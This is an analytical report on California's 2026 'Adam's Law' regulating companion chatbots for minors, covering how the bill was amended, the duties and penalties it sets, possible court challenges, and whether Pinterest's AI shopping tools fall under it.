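The April amendments show the industry's influence most clearly. The Chamber's coalition had suggested tying two of the bill's harms to existing law, with the phrase "privacy rights protected by state or federal law". The Senate privacy committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, proposed that change in response to the concerns it had heard. Padilla accepted it, and the phrase is now in the statute. The same analysis records the coalition's complaint about sharing audit reports with private advocacy groups and suggests removing the provision, which Padilla also did. But the amendments also made the bill stricter in places, for example by cutting the deadline for alerting parents from 24 hours to 12.

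TechNet also got part of what it wanted. The Assembly committee suggested aligning the bill with SB 243, and the August text deleted SB 243's three duties towards known minors, which ended the conflict over reminders. SB 243's crisis protocol remains, so companies that admit children will still have to follow two sets of crisis rules.

Other changes have possible explanations that do not involve companies. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted a stronger bill, had recommended audits every two years instead of every year. The Attorney General's yearly report may have been removed because of its cost to the state. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews spending, had listed it among the few duties the bill would give the state's Department of Justice. The committee passed the bill on 13 August, and four days later the report was no longer in it.

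The exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million fits the American Innovators Network's complaint about costs, though nothing in the record connects the two. The threshold is generous for a measure meant to help startups, since a company with $400 million in annual revenue would qualify.

The final amendments are the hardest to explain. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that Sam Altman tried to lobby Newsom before the bill passed, but said it was unclear what role, if any, Altman had in the changes. OpenAI would not comment on the record about the outreach, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether OpenAI influenced the limits on families' lawsuits, but there is no evidence that it did.

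### OpenAI's endorsement

In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, the day of those amendments, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" SB 1119 and presented the bill as building on safety measures the company already favoured. It published its reasons on 31 August, shortly before the final votes, in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote that the bill set meaningful safeguards while preserving young people's access to tools that help them learn and create. O'Leary added that California could set a strong standard while the federal government had not acted.

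OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping teenagers on ChatGPT, and a law like AB 1064 might have forced it to shut them out. Adam's Law lets them stay, with parental controls of a kind that OpenAI had begun to build in 2025. The endorsement shows that OpenAI could accept the final text, but not that it would have accepted the version of 17 August, which included a general duty and punitive damages.

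*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents the negotiation as a sign that OpenAI had changed its approach to state regulation. OpenAI also backed three other Californian AI bills, two of them on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. At the same time, it asked Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI.

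The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 69 votes to 4 on 31 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 39 to 0 the same day. Padilla's office gave the Assembly count as 64 to 4, perhaps because some members added their votes after the first tally. OpenAI had just endorsed the bill. Matthew and Maria Raine, who were still suing the company over their son's death, also supported it, calling it "a serious and much needed step forward".

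## September 2026: what the law requires and the choices it leaves a company

Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026 with a set of other bills on children's use of the internet, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law doesn't oblige a company to admit children, and it doesn't forbid it either. A company with a chatbot in California has four options:

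1. It can keep the product outside the definition of a companion chatbot, so that the law does not apply.
2. It can offer a companion chatbot to adults only, check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.
3. It can admit children and take on every duty in the law.
4. It can skip the age checks and give all users the protections meant for children.

### Staying outside the definition

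On paper, a company's cheapest option is to change its chatbot so that the law doesn't cover it. Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot and three of its exclusions from SB 243. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a commentary from the law firm ZwillGen, read the definition as covering any system that can recall a user's past interactions and can meet social needs when a user prompts it to. On that reading, a company could avoid the law by removing memory between conversations or by limiting the chatbot to a narrow task.

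The enacted text adds exclusions for colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only for educational use, and for employers that offer one only to their own staff. High schools have no such exclusion. The wording exempts the university itself, but does not clearly exempt a company that supplies its chatbot.

The main drawback of treating a product as outside the definition is legal risk. The law has no procedure for certifying that a product is outside it, so a company may learn that it was wrong only when a prosecutor sues. By then the product might have run for years without age checks or the other safeguards. The law sets penalties only for negligent and intentional violations, and a company that had taken careful legal advice might persuade a court that its mistake was neither. An update could also bring a product within the definition, for example by giving a shopping assistant a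 memory, even if nobody at the company meant to build a companion.

### Adults only

A company that keeps children out has few duties under Adam's Law. It must determine its users' ages and, from 1 July 2027, publish a general description of how it does so. The requirements for risk assessments, audits and design do not apply to it. SB 243 still applies, so the company also needs a crisis protocol for its adult users.

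A company that bars minors pays for age checks and loses its younger users. Character.AI has more than 21 million accounts in the United States, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Some adults may also leave rather than prove their age.

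It is less clear what the company owes when children get in anyway. The full duties fall on an operator "who allows child users once age has been determined", and the design rules apply if the operator "permits" a child to use the chatbot. The law defines neither verb. The answer probably depends on how the child got in:

- **The phone reports the wrong age.** A 15-year-old uses a phone that her father set up with his own birth date. The phone tells the app that she is an adult, and the company relies on that. It has determined her age in the way the law prescribes and has not chosen to admit children, so it probably does not owe the full duties.
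- **The company never checks.** Its terms of service ban under-18s, but anyone can sign up. The company has broken the age duty, and prosecutors can seek a penalty for each affected child. Whether it also owes the full duties is doubtful. Because it has determined nobody's age, a literal reader could conclude that it owes less than a company that checks ages and openly admits teenagers. A court might well reject that result and hold that a company which lets anyone in permits children to enter.
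- **The child reveals her age later.** A user whom the phone reported as an adult tells the chatbot that she is 14, and the company knows this but lets her continue. Here prosecutors would have their best argument that the company permits a child to use the service. How much attention a company must pay to such clues may depend on the rules for age signals in AB 1043, which Adam's Law borrows.

Prosecutors can check the published description against what the company does. The company must keep the description accurate, so describing age checks on its website that it does not carry out would itself be a violation.

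### Admitting children

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT, and if it continues to do so it will have to meet every requirement in the law. Some requirements affect the product itself, including its default settings, the outputs it must not produce and the limits on advertising. The others require the company to examine its chatbot, publicly describe its safeguards and let an outsider inspect them.

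#### Risk assessments

From July 2027 a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how it performs. A company that wanted to add voice to a text chatbot in September 2027 would probably need an assessment first. It would have to evaluate four kinds of harm that a child might suffer from using the chatbot:

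- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects;
- discrimination that state or federal law already forbids.

The written assessment summarises the results and describes the methods. It cites the research and public benchmarks (standard tests) that the company consulted, and describes any child-safety experts who helped develop new tests, though the company does not have to consult experts. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This requirement is useful because a developer can tune a model to do well on a test it knows, and a standard test may miss a conversation that turns dangerous over several weeks.

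The company must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate each risk it has identified. This is a weakness, because a company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer risks to mitigate. The company does not have to publish the assessment or send it to the state, so the first outsider to read it may be an auditor.

One assessment can cover a comparable set of chatbots. On an app where users invent the characters, one who teaches algebra and one who plays a jealous boyfriend pose quite different risks to a 14-year-old, though the company might argue that thousands of characters are comparable because they run on the same model. A company can also reuse an assessment it made under another law if the scope and effect are substantially similar.

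#### Safety policies and incident reports

The child safety policy is the part that parents will be able to read. It describes how the company designed the chatbot to prevent the four kinds of harm and how the chatbot responds when it detects one. It also covers the company's age checks, including how the company identifies likely children, and its compliance with the rules on crises, default settings, outputs, data and advertising. Because the law requires only a "high-level description", a company could probably comply with a page or two of generalities.

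The company must also give the public a way to report risks to children directly to it. A teacher who sees a worrying conversation on a pupil's phone could use this. The company does not have to publish these reports or pass them to the state. The Attorney General must set up a separate channel for consumers' complaints by 1 January 2028.

The law requires more of a company after a serious incident. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in an exportable form. It must also keep them if it has alerted a parent to an imminent threat. It may not delete the child's account while it holds those records. Suits such as the Raines' depend heavily on what the chatbot and the child wrote to each other, so the duty to keep them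 may matter more to families than the published policy does.

#### Audits

A child safety audit mainly examines whether the company has set up and followed the policies and practices that the law requires. The auditor describes the company's safeguards, its internal controls and any material departures from the law. The auditor must also report on the tests the company ran on its safeguards, but does not have to test the chatbot.

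The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later. A chatbot released in March 2028 could therefore operate for nine months without an audit. After the first audit, a company needs another every two years, and also before any substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. A company has some incentive to find no increase, because that saves it the expense and delay of an audit, though the next auditor could examine the assessment.

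Companies with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032. Many makers of dedicated companion apps probably fall below that figure. If so, the first audits will mostly cover general-purpose chatbots from large companies, and these smaller companies will have three more years.

The Legislature enacted two versions of the audit section of Adam's Law. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, which Newsom signed the day before he signed Adam's Law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, as expected, the shorter version will apply. It leaves out the longer version's rules on auditor independence, including a ban on making an auditor's pay depend on the result. It also leaves out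 a requirement for the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official summary of Adam's Law still mentions one.

The public will see little of the audit's results. The company must send a summary to the Attorney General within 30 business days of receiving the audit and post a more general one on its website within 90 days. A senior officer must confirm that the summary sent to the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. If the Attorney General obtains the full report, the state must keep it confidential but can use it in enforcement.

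### Giving everyone the children's protections

A company can avoid checking ages if it treats every user as a possible child. It must then apply the design rules and the limits on data and advertising to adults too. By default, the chatbot would keep no memory between conversations, send no push notifications and allow an adult no more than two hours of use a day. The company could lift those defaults only once it had actual knowledge that the user was not a child.

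A company that chose this option would probably still check the ages of users who asked for more than the limits allow. The option might suit a small developer whose users ask short questions and rarely notice the limits. It would work poorly for a companion app, because memory and long conversations are much of what adults use one for.

Skipping age checks would also give some families less choice. When a company knows a user is 15, a linked parent can lengthen sessions or switch on memory. If the company skips age checks, the defaults stay fixed until it knows the user is an adult, so on a literal reading even a parent could not change them. The company would also struggle to use the law's leeway on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds, because it would not know which users were that age.

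A company that extends the protections for children to everyone, without determining users' ages, may have less paperwork. The enacted text lists the protections it must extend as the design rules and the limits on data and advertising, but not risk assessments, safety policies or audits. Those three apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined". The company could argue that it is exempt from them because it has determined nobody's age. Prosecutors could answer that a service open to everyone plainly allows children, which seems the more sensible reading. A company that chose this option to avoid an audit would be taking a considerable risk.

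### The timetable and a six-month gap

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin six months later. The age signals it relies on also start on 1 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Age Verification Signals in Software Applications and Online Services*.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The duty to determine ages or protect everyone begins; SB 243's three duties towards known minors end |
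| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, published policies, design rules, record-keeping, and limits on data and advertising begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Companies must have tested their safety controls with children and parents; the Attorney General's complaints channel is due |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits are due from companies with revenue of $500 million or more |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

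The age duty starts before the duties on design and advertising because its section has no delayed date. A company that does not check ages must give everyone the protections in the design and advertising sections, but those sections will not be in force in the first half of 2027. Such a company most likely has no protections to apply until July, in which case the age duty would have little effect for those six months.

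A more serious problem is that from January to the end of June 2027, neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law will require companies to give known minors AI notices and break reminders, or to take measures against sexually explicit content. Adam's Law deletes these duties from SB 243 and does not delay the deletion. Eichen and Leong say the duties that replace them start on 1 July.

The gap appears to be a by-product of the August amendments. TechNet had complained that the two laws overlapped, and the amendments removed the overlap. Nothing in the enacted text suggests that legislators wanted a break in protection. SB 243's crisis protocol and its general rule against passing a chatbot off as human stay in force during the gap.

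The practical effect may be small. Companies have already built the reminders and filters, and they have little reason to remove them for six months and then restore or replace them. A company that did so could also have to explain its decision in a product liability suit. Still, a company that failed to filter sexual content for a known 13-year-old in March 2027 would not violate either chatbot law by that failure alone. The Legislature could close the gap with an urgent bill early that year.

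Adam's Law will also ban operators from selling personal information they gather from children through a companion chatbot, but only from 1 July 2027. Character.AI planned to auction its platform and its users' private chats on 1 December 2026, seven months before the ban takes effect. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general in opposing the sale. His office said the sale had no safeguards for the people whose conversations were included.

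### Penalties and families' lawsuits

The Attorney General, district attorneys and certain city and county lawyers can sue to enforce Adam's Law, seeking up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Among these officials, only the Attorney General can ask for an order that makes a company change its conduct. A local prosecutor's office keeps the penalties it wins, which gives it a financial reason to bring cases.

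Suppose a company leaves memory switched on by default for 10,000 children in California. For that single violation, the maximum penalties are:

- if the company was negligent, 10,000 × $5,000 = **$50 million**;
- if it acted intentionally, 10,000 × $15,000 = **$150 million**.

If the company had also left push notifications on for the same children, prosecutors could allege a second violation and ask for twice as much. They would not need to prove that any child came to harm. But the law does not define an "affected" child, and the company might argue that children who never opened the app during that period do not count. It is also unclear whether failing to show a child ten notices counts as one violation or ten. The Chamber of Commerce included this ambiguity among its complaints about the bill.

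Penalties could be far larger for a service with many users. If about one in nine of Character.AI's 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors were in California, matching the state's share of the population, the state would have roughly 230,000 of them. One negligent violation that affected them all would carry a maximum penalty of about $1.2 billion. Courts can order much less, but a company with many young users has to consider such a figure when deciding whether to admit them.

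Families have a narrower right to sue. They can seek damages and an order that makes the company change its conduct, but only if the child suffered actual harm because the company broke the rules on crisis protocols, default settings, AI notices, forbidden outputs or safeguards such as usage reminders. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Adam's Law gives families no right to sue over a failed age check, a missing risk assessment or audit, or the misuse of a child's data. They also cannot use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows some private suits over business practices that break other laws, to sue over a breach of Adam's Law.

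Adam's Law will leave families worse off than SB 243 does in one respect. SB 243 lets an injured person claim $1,000 per violation even if the actual damages are smaller, and until the end of 2026 this covers the three duties towards known minors. Adam's Law sets no minimum, so families can claim only the damages they can prove, plus legal fees. A parent whose child never received a break reminder would have to show what harm that caused, which may be very difficult.

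As with SB 243, families can still bring product liability suits and other claims under existing law. Legislators took punitive damages out of the bill, but courts can still award them in such suits where the general law allows. A family whose child got into an adults-only service would probably have to rely on those claims or on SB 243's crisis protocol.

### Challenges in court and in Washington

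No company or trade group appears to have sued to block Adam's Law by early December 2026. But in the first week of November, Meta, Google and TikTok each sued over another California law, AB 1709, which bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll to under-16s. They argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech (Lecher 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). They also rely on Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post (Law360, *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*).

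The free-speech argument would apply to Adam's Law more easily than the Section 230 argument. A rule against excessively flattering a child governs the content of a chatbot's answers, so a company could call it a restriction on speech. Section 230 fits less well because the company's own system writes those answers.

Opponents could also reuse arguments that NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, made in a brief defending an order against another Californian law on children's online services. NetChoice argued that compulsory age estimation violates the First Amendment and that the other law's ban on "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, is too vague to be constitutional. Adam's Law has both an age duty and a ban on dark patterns, though its ban covers only the design of the controls and safety features that Adam's Law requires.

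NetChoice is also challenging a state law that requires mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the government may not make a service "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A company might make the same objection to the notices in Adam's Law, but it would be harder to object to telling a child that a chatbot is AI, which is a plain fact, than to a warning on a disputed question of health.

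Courts have ruled both ways on such laws. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws on AI deepfakes, one under the First Amendment and the other under Section 230. That September, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that NetChoice could not block the age checks in the state's 2024 social media law, at least for the time being, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. Adam's Law uses that law's standard when a device's signal cannot establish a user's age, so the ruling helps California. If a court struck down one provision of Adam's Law, the others could survive because the Legislature made them severable.

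No one has sued over Adam's Law so far, but that is weak evidence that companies accept it. The three companies challenged AB 1709 about two months before it was due to take effect. On a similar schedule, a challenge to the main duties of Adam's Law would come in spring 2027.

The federal government has not challenged Adam's Law either. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 sets out a process for discouraging and contesting state AI laws. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the Justice Department's first attempt to invalidate one under the order appears to have been in Colorado. The department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a law on algorithmic discrimination, which has little in common with rules on children's chatbots.

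Congress could override state laws directly, and politicians in Washington made several proposals to do so in 2026. A House draft in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The suspension might not have applied to Adam's Law, because that law mostly governs what companies offer to users. The same month, the White House was negotiating a deal in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass federal laws on children's online safety and age verification, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and impose a federal duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

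Congress had enacted none of these by December, and the November elections made the outcome harder to predict. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and that it was not yet clear what they would do about AI. The president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto any bill they pass, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Democrats hold two thirds of neither. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president would therefore have to agree on any federal law that displaced Adam's Law, which seems unlikely before July 2027.

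## September to November 2026: Pinterest rules out companion AI

Pinterest endorsed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, the day Newsom signed it, and said in the same statement that it does not build companion AI. Pinterest has no obligations under the law if its chatbots also fall outside the law's definition of a companion chatbot. That definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whereas Pinterest defines companion AI by a product's purpose.

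### The statement of 10 September

*Pinterest rules out companion AI as California enacts Adam's Law* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Pinterest commended Newsom for signing the law and Padilla, Wicks and Bauer-Kahan for their leadership. Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, called the law "a smart step" and said that companies "need clear guardrails and real accountability" as companion chatbots appear, "including in widely used social media platforms". He named no platform, but he seems most likely to have meant Meta, which had offered AI characters on Instagram.

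In the statement, companion chatbots are products built to simulate friendship, romance or emotional dependence, and Pinterest says this is a line it does not cross. The company adds that it does not build AI to mimic human relationships or design products that keep young people emotionally tethered to a machine. It calls this a deliberate choice and cites four existing safeguards:

- Only adults can use Pinterest Assistant, its conversational search tool.
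- The Assistant is meant to redirect harmful or inappropriate conversations.
- Accounts of users under 16 are always private.
- Teenagers have limited social features.

None of these was new, and Pinterest did not present them as new. The statement kept the adults-only limit, which dates from October 2025, when Pinterest released a test version of the Assistant to American users aged 18 and over. At the launch Pinterest promised "wider availability" within weeks or months, without saying whether that might include younger users. By September 2026 it had still not admitted them.

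The last two safeguards have little to do with AI. A private account protects a 14-year-old from strangers but does not affect what a chatbot tells her.

Pinterest's endorsement came too late to help the bill through the Legislature. Rijo points out that the company used the name Adam's Law throughout without mentioning Adam Raine.

### The survey Pinterest cites

Pinterest cites a national study in *JAMA Network Open*, a medical journal, to show why chatbots need rules. According to Pinterest, the study found that roughly one in eight American teenagers and young adults turn to generative AI, including companion chatbots, when they want advice about their mental health. Some two thirds of that group ask for it monthly or more often. That works out to roughly one in twelve asking for such advice every month.

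The statement has a footnote marker but no footnote. Rijo found a matching study by Ryan McBain and colleagues, which the journal published on 7 November 2025. They describe it as the first nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 about using generative AI for advice during emotional distress.

McBain's one-in-eight figure measures how many young people seek mental health advice from chatbots, not how many children use companion chatbots or are harmed by them. It would include a 16-year-old who asks ChatGPT how to stop panicking before an exam, even if she never treats it as a friend, but not a boy who talks to a romantic character every night without asking it for help. This may be one reason the figure is so far below Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had tried a companion chatbot. McBain's age range also includes people aged 18 to 21, whom Adam's Law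 does not treat as children.

It is better evidence for the crisis protocols in Californian law, because it suggests that some young people take their distress to whatever chatbot they have. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and adds that many users turn to them for emotional or mental health support. If people seek this support from any chatbot, a company cannot assume that they will use its product only as intended, which is a problem for Pinterest's own definition.

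### Pinterest Assistant and Ask Pinterest

Pinterest Assistant is a search tool inside the main Pinterest app. A user taps a microphone icon and says what she wants, for example throw pillows to match her living room. The Assistant draws on her saved pictures (which Pinterest calls Pins), her collections and collages, and the activity of people with similar tastes. It then shows her pictures of products and talks about them. ChannelX's *New Pinterest Assistant AI feature for enhanced discovery and shopping* (2025) gives Pinterest's description of the tool at launch.

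The model behind the Assistant accepts speech, text and images. In one example from *Pinterest’s new AI shopping assistant helps you pick a fit*, the Assistant showed tennis-style outfits, described them aloud and offered to look for more preppy or more casual versions. Pinterest keeps the spoken replies short so that the pictures convey most of the information. It built the core model itself, using data from its users, and added some off-the-shelf models for basic language processing.

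Pinterest's marketing in October 2025 was warmer than its statement in September 2026. It compared the Assistant's suggestions to "a best friend suggesting the perfect new look". Ready said people would be able to shop as they would "with that person who knows them best". This was ordinary advertising copy a year before companies had to worry about Adam's Law, but a lawyer could now quote it against Pinterest.

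In June 2026 Pinterest announced Ask Pinterest, a separate, experimental app with limited access in the United States. ChannelX's *Pinterest’s new AI tools for the discovery era* (2026) lists the kinds of task it is for: planning a dinner party on a budget, finding a personal gift or furnishing a room over time. These take several steps and perhaps several weeks, so the app is designed to keep context between sessions. A user who has told it that her flat is small, for example, should not have to say so again when she returns to look for a sofa.

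Pinterest will use what it learns from the test in its main app. *Pinterest launches an experimental AI shopping app called ‘Ask Pinterest’* reports that the conversational approach "could eventually find its way" into the main app. If the Assistant gains the same memory, the legal questions about the experimental app will apply to it too.

Pinterest gave no minimum age for Ask Pinterest in its June announcement. The September statement, as Rijo reports it, limits the Assistant to adults but does not apply that limit to Ask Pinterest. Anyone aged 13 or over can open an ordinary Pinterest account in the United States. The Ask Pinterest test may well admit only adults, but neither announcement makes this clear.

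### Does the legal definition cover them?

Pinterest describes companion chatbots in terms of their purpose. Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243* does too, introducing them as systems "designed to mimic human behavior". But the statutory test does not consider purpose, so a company could honestly say that it never intended to simulate friendship and still have made a companion chatbot.

The table applies each part of the definition to the two products, as Pinterest describes them.

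| Part of the definition | Pinterest Assistant | Ask Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language interface | Yes; users speak to it | Yes; it is conversational |
| Adaptive, human-like responses | Probably; replies are spoken and personalised, but short | Probably; it handles longer conversations |
| Capable of meeting social needs | Doubtful | Doubtful, though longer conversations leave more room for it |
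| Human traits | Some, including a voice | Unclear |
| Able to sustain a relationship over several interactions | Weak case; it knows the user's tastes from saved Pins | Stronger case; it keeps context across sessions |

Pinterest has a good argument that neither product meets a social need. Someone who wants curtains has a practical problem, and the Assistant answers mostly with pictures. Remembering a customer's sofa budget also does little to create a relationship. If that were enough, any shop that kept order histories and added a chatbot might be running a companion service, which legislators probably didn't intend.

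The argument for covering the products starts from the vagueness of "social needs". The law firm Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* advises companies to check carefully if their conversational tools adapt to users over time, personalise interactions or are marketed as supportive or relational. The Assistant personalises its suggestions, and Pinterest has compared it to a best friend. Ask Pinterest adapts over time.

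Shopping can be social, too. People often ask a friend what to wear on a first date, one of the uses Pinterest suggests for the Assistant, and they may want reassurance as well as a dress. Fraser and colleagues, whom the California Assembly committee's analysts quote, warn that features such as personalisation can strengthen the impression that someone is present. They were writing about companion apps, but a personalised voice in a shopping app could have a similar, milder effect.

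A court could learn more from a simple test than from the marketing. Suppose a user tells the Assistant she has just moved to a new city, knows nobody and wants her bedroom to feel less lonely. If it shows her lamps and blankets, Pinterest's position is strong. If it sympathises, asks how she is coping and brings the subject up again next week, a prosecutor has a useful example. The redirection Pinterest describes might not prevent the second response, because loneliness is not a harmful or inappropriate topic.

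#### The exclusion for business bots

Pinterest could also rely on the exclusion for bots used only for customer service and certain other business tasks. In ordinary speech, helping someone find a product is a kind of customer service, but the phrase can also mean something narrower, such as dealing with orders, refunds and complaints. The narrower meaning would be harder for Pinterest to meet because it mostly shows people goods that other companies sell.

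California's exemption includes the word "only" and depends on how a bot is used, so the Assistant could lose the exemption if people regularly have personal conversations with it. Pinterest's definition depends on purpose instead, as does a New York law that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, exempts chatbots "designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

The exclusion for stand-alone voice assistants does not help, because the Assistant is part of a phone app.

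#### What Pinterest would owe

The Assistant, as Pinterest describes it, is probably not a companion chatbot. Ask Pinterest comes closer to being one. It keeps context between sessions, which appears to satisfy half of the test as Eichen and Leong read it. Whether it also meets social needs, the other half, depends on how it handles conversations unrelated to shopping.

If both products are outside the definition, Pinterest has no duties for them under Adam's Law or SB 243. It could then open the Assistant to teenagers without any of the safeguards either law requires, although other laws would still apply.

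If the Assistant meets the definition of a companion chatbot, Pinterest is offering one to adults only. It would have to check ages and publicly describe how. SB 243's crisis protocol would matter sooner because it already applies, and redirecting a harmful conversation alone would not satisfy it.

Ask Pinterest could be more expensive if the definition covers it and teenagers can use it. Pinterest would then have to meet the full set of duties towards children, including default limits on memory. Those limits would remove the main difference between Ask Pinterest and the Assistant, at least for users under 16, unless a linked parent switched memory back on. Pinterest would also need an outside audit by 2029. It is very unlikely to qualify for the audit exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million, since it recently committed $4 billion to Amazon Web Services, according to Retail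 Dive.

Applying the children's protections to everyone would not suit Ask Pinterest, because adults would also lose the memory by default. Closing the test to under-18s would be much simpler. The app is experimental and few people can use it, so Pinterest would lose little. The company could also make the same claim about both products. Pinterest would still need a reliable way to tell who is an adult.

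### How Pinterest knows that a user is an adult

Pinterest asks users for their birthday, partly to separate teenagers from adults, according to its help page for teenagers. According to its page for parents in 2024, anyone who had entered an age under 18 and then tried to edit it in the app had to send more information to an outside company for confirmation.

The check on edits makes it harder for a 15-year-old who gave her real birthday to change her listed age to an adult's. It doesn't stop one who claimed to be 20 when she signed up, because she has no reason to edit her birthday, and she could presumably open the Assistant. Pinterest may have added other checks since 2024, but a self-reported birthday and a check on edits are weak support for a claim that only adults can use the product.

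Ready has made much the same criticism of the industry. In an opinion article, *Pinterest CEO* (Ready, 2024), he argued that parents need an accurate age-verification system to stop children lying about their ages, and he asked Congress to make digital IDs the national standard. If the Assistant turns out to be a companion chatbot, Pinterest will need to do more than ask users for their birthday, because Adam's Law does not accept a self-declared age.

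Pinterest would prefer app stores to verify users' ages. In December 2025 it endorsed the App Store Accountability Act, a federal bill that would require them to do so and to link children's accounts to a parent's. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Ready said this would make the app store "a one-stop shop for age verification". The bill would also ban the sale of age data collected for verification, according to Biometric Update's *Pinterest lines up behind Meta to endorse App Store Accountability Act*.

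If app stores checked ages, a family would have to prove a child's age only once, and fewer companies would handle identity documents. Much of the work would also move from Pinterest to Apple and Google. Biometric Update notes that Meta likes the approach for that reason, so Pinterest agrees with the company it seems to have criticised in September about who should check ages. An app-store check would not, by itself, cover people who open Pinterest's website in a browser.

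### What Pinterest gains from the endorsement

Pinterest gave up very little by endorsing Adam's Law. If it has described its own products correctly, it has nothing to redesign, while competitors that offer chatbots to teenagers face risk assessments, audits and possible penalties. American state legislatures were also passing chatbot laws without Pinterest's help. They introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services.

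Pinterest has a commercial interest in its reputation with young people. Generation Z, roughly those born between 1997 and 2012, makes up more than half of its users, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest teens re-Pin 64% more, avoid posting selfies, data shows* (2026). The company tells advertisers that teenagers come to the app with something in mind rather than just to scroll.

Pinterest had made that case at length nine days before its statement on Adam's Law. *The wellbeing edit* (Pinterest, 2026), a report based on interviews and the company's own data, finds that teenagers save 64% more pictures per user than other age groups and search 44% more. Pinterest says they spend less time there each week than in other digital spaces. One 15-year-old boy calls the app "my safe little spot". Pinterest chose the quotations and figures, so they clearly show how the company wants parents and advertisers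 to see the app, but they are weak evidence of how it affects teenagers. *Pinterest promotes its role in teen well-being* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the report as part of a campaign about time spent offline that has been central to Pinterest's promotion this year. The statement on companion AI fits the same campaign.

Ready had taken an even stricter position in March, calling on governments to ban social media for everyone under 16. He made the call in an essay posted while a Los Angeles jury was considering claims that Google's and Meta's apps harm young people's mental health, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Pinterest CEO calls for ban on social media for youth under 16* (2026). He named Australia's ban as a model. That ban does not appear to cover Pinterest, which calls itself a "visual search and discovery platform" and contrasts itself with social media. eSafety, the Australian regulator,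 describes Pinterest accounts for 13- to 15-year-olds.

In March, Pinterest supported strict rules for social media while placing itself outside that category, and in September it did the same with companion AI. This does not make either rule bad, but a company's support for a law is more informative when the law will burden that company.

Pinterest has real safeguards for teenagers, but it adopted some of them after outside pressure. The private accounts for under-16s date from 2023. In March of that year, NBC News reported that men were using Pinterest to make sexualised collections of pictures of little girls. A group of senators then wrote to the company that it "should not have taken national media coverage" to make it act, in a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2023). Young users were already important to the business. Marketing Dive reported that Generation Z was Pinterest's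 fastest-growing group, and placed its new protections among those that social media companies had introduced after being criticised.

eSafety describes the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds as always private. Those of 16- and 17-year-olds are private by default, but they can make them public. From 16 they can also open a business account, which is always public. Comments are off by default for teenagers, and only people who follow each other can exchange messages, according to Pinterest. These settings limit contact between people more tightly than many social apps do, and their commercial value to Pinterest does not make them less useful to a teenager.

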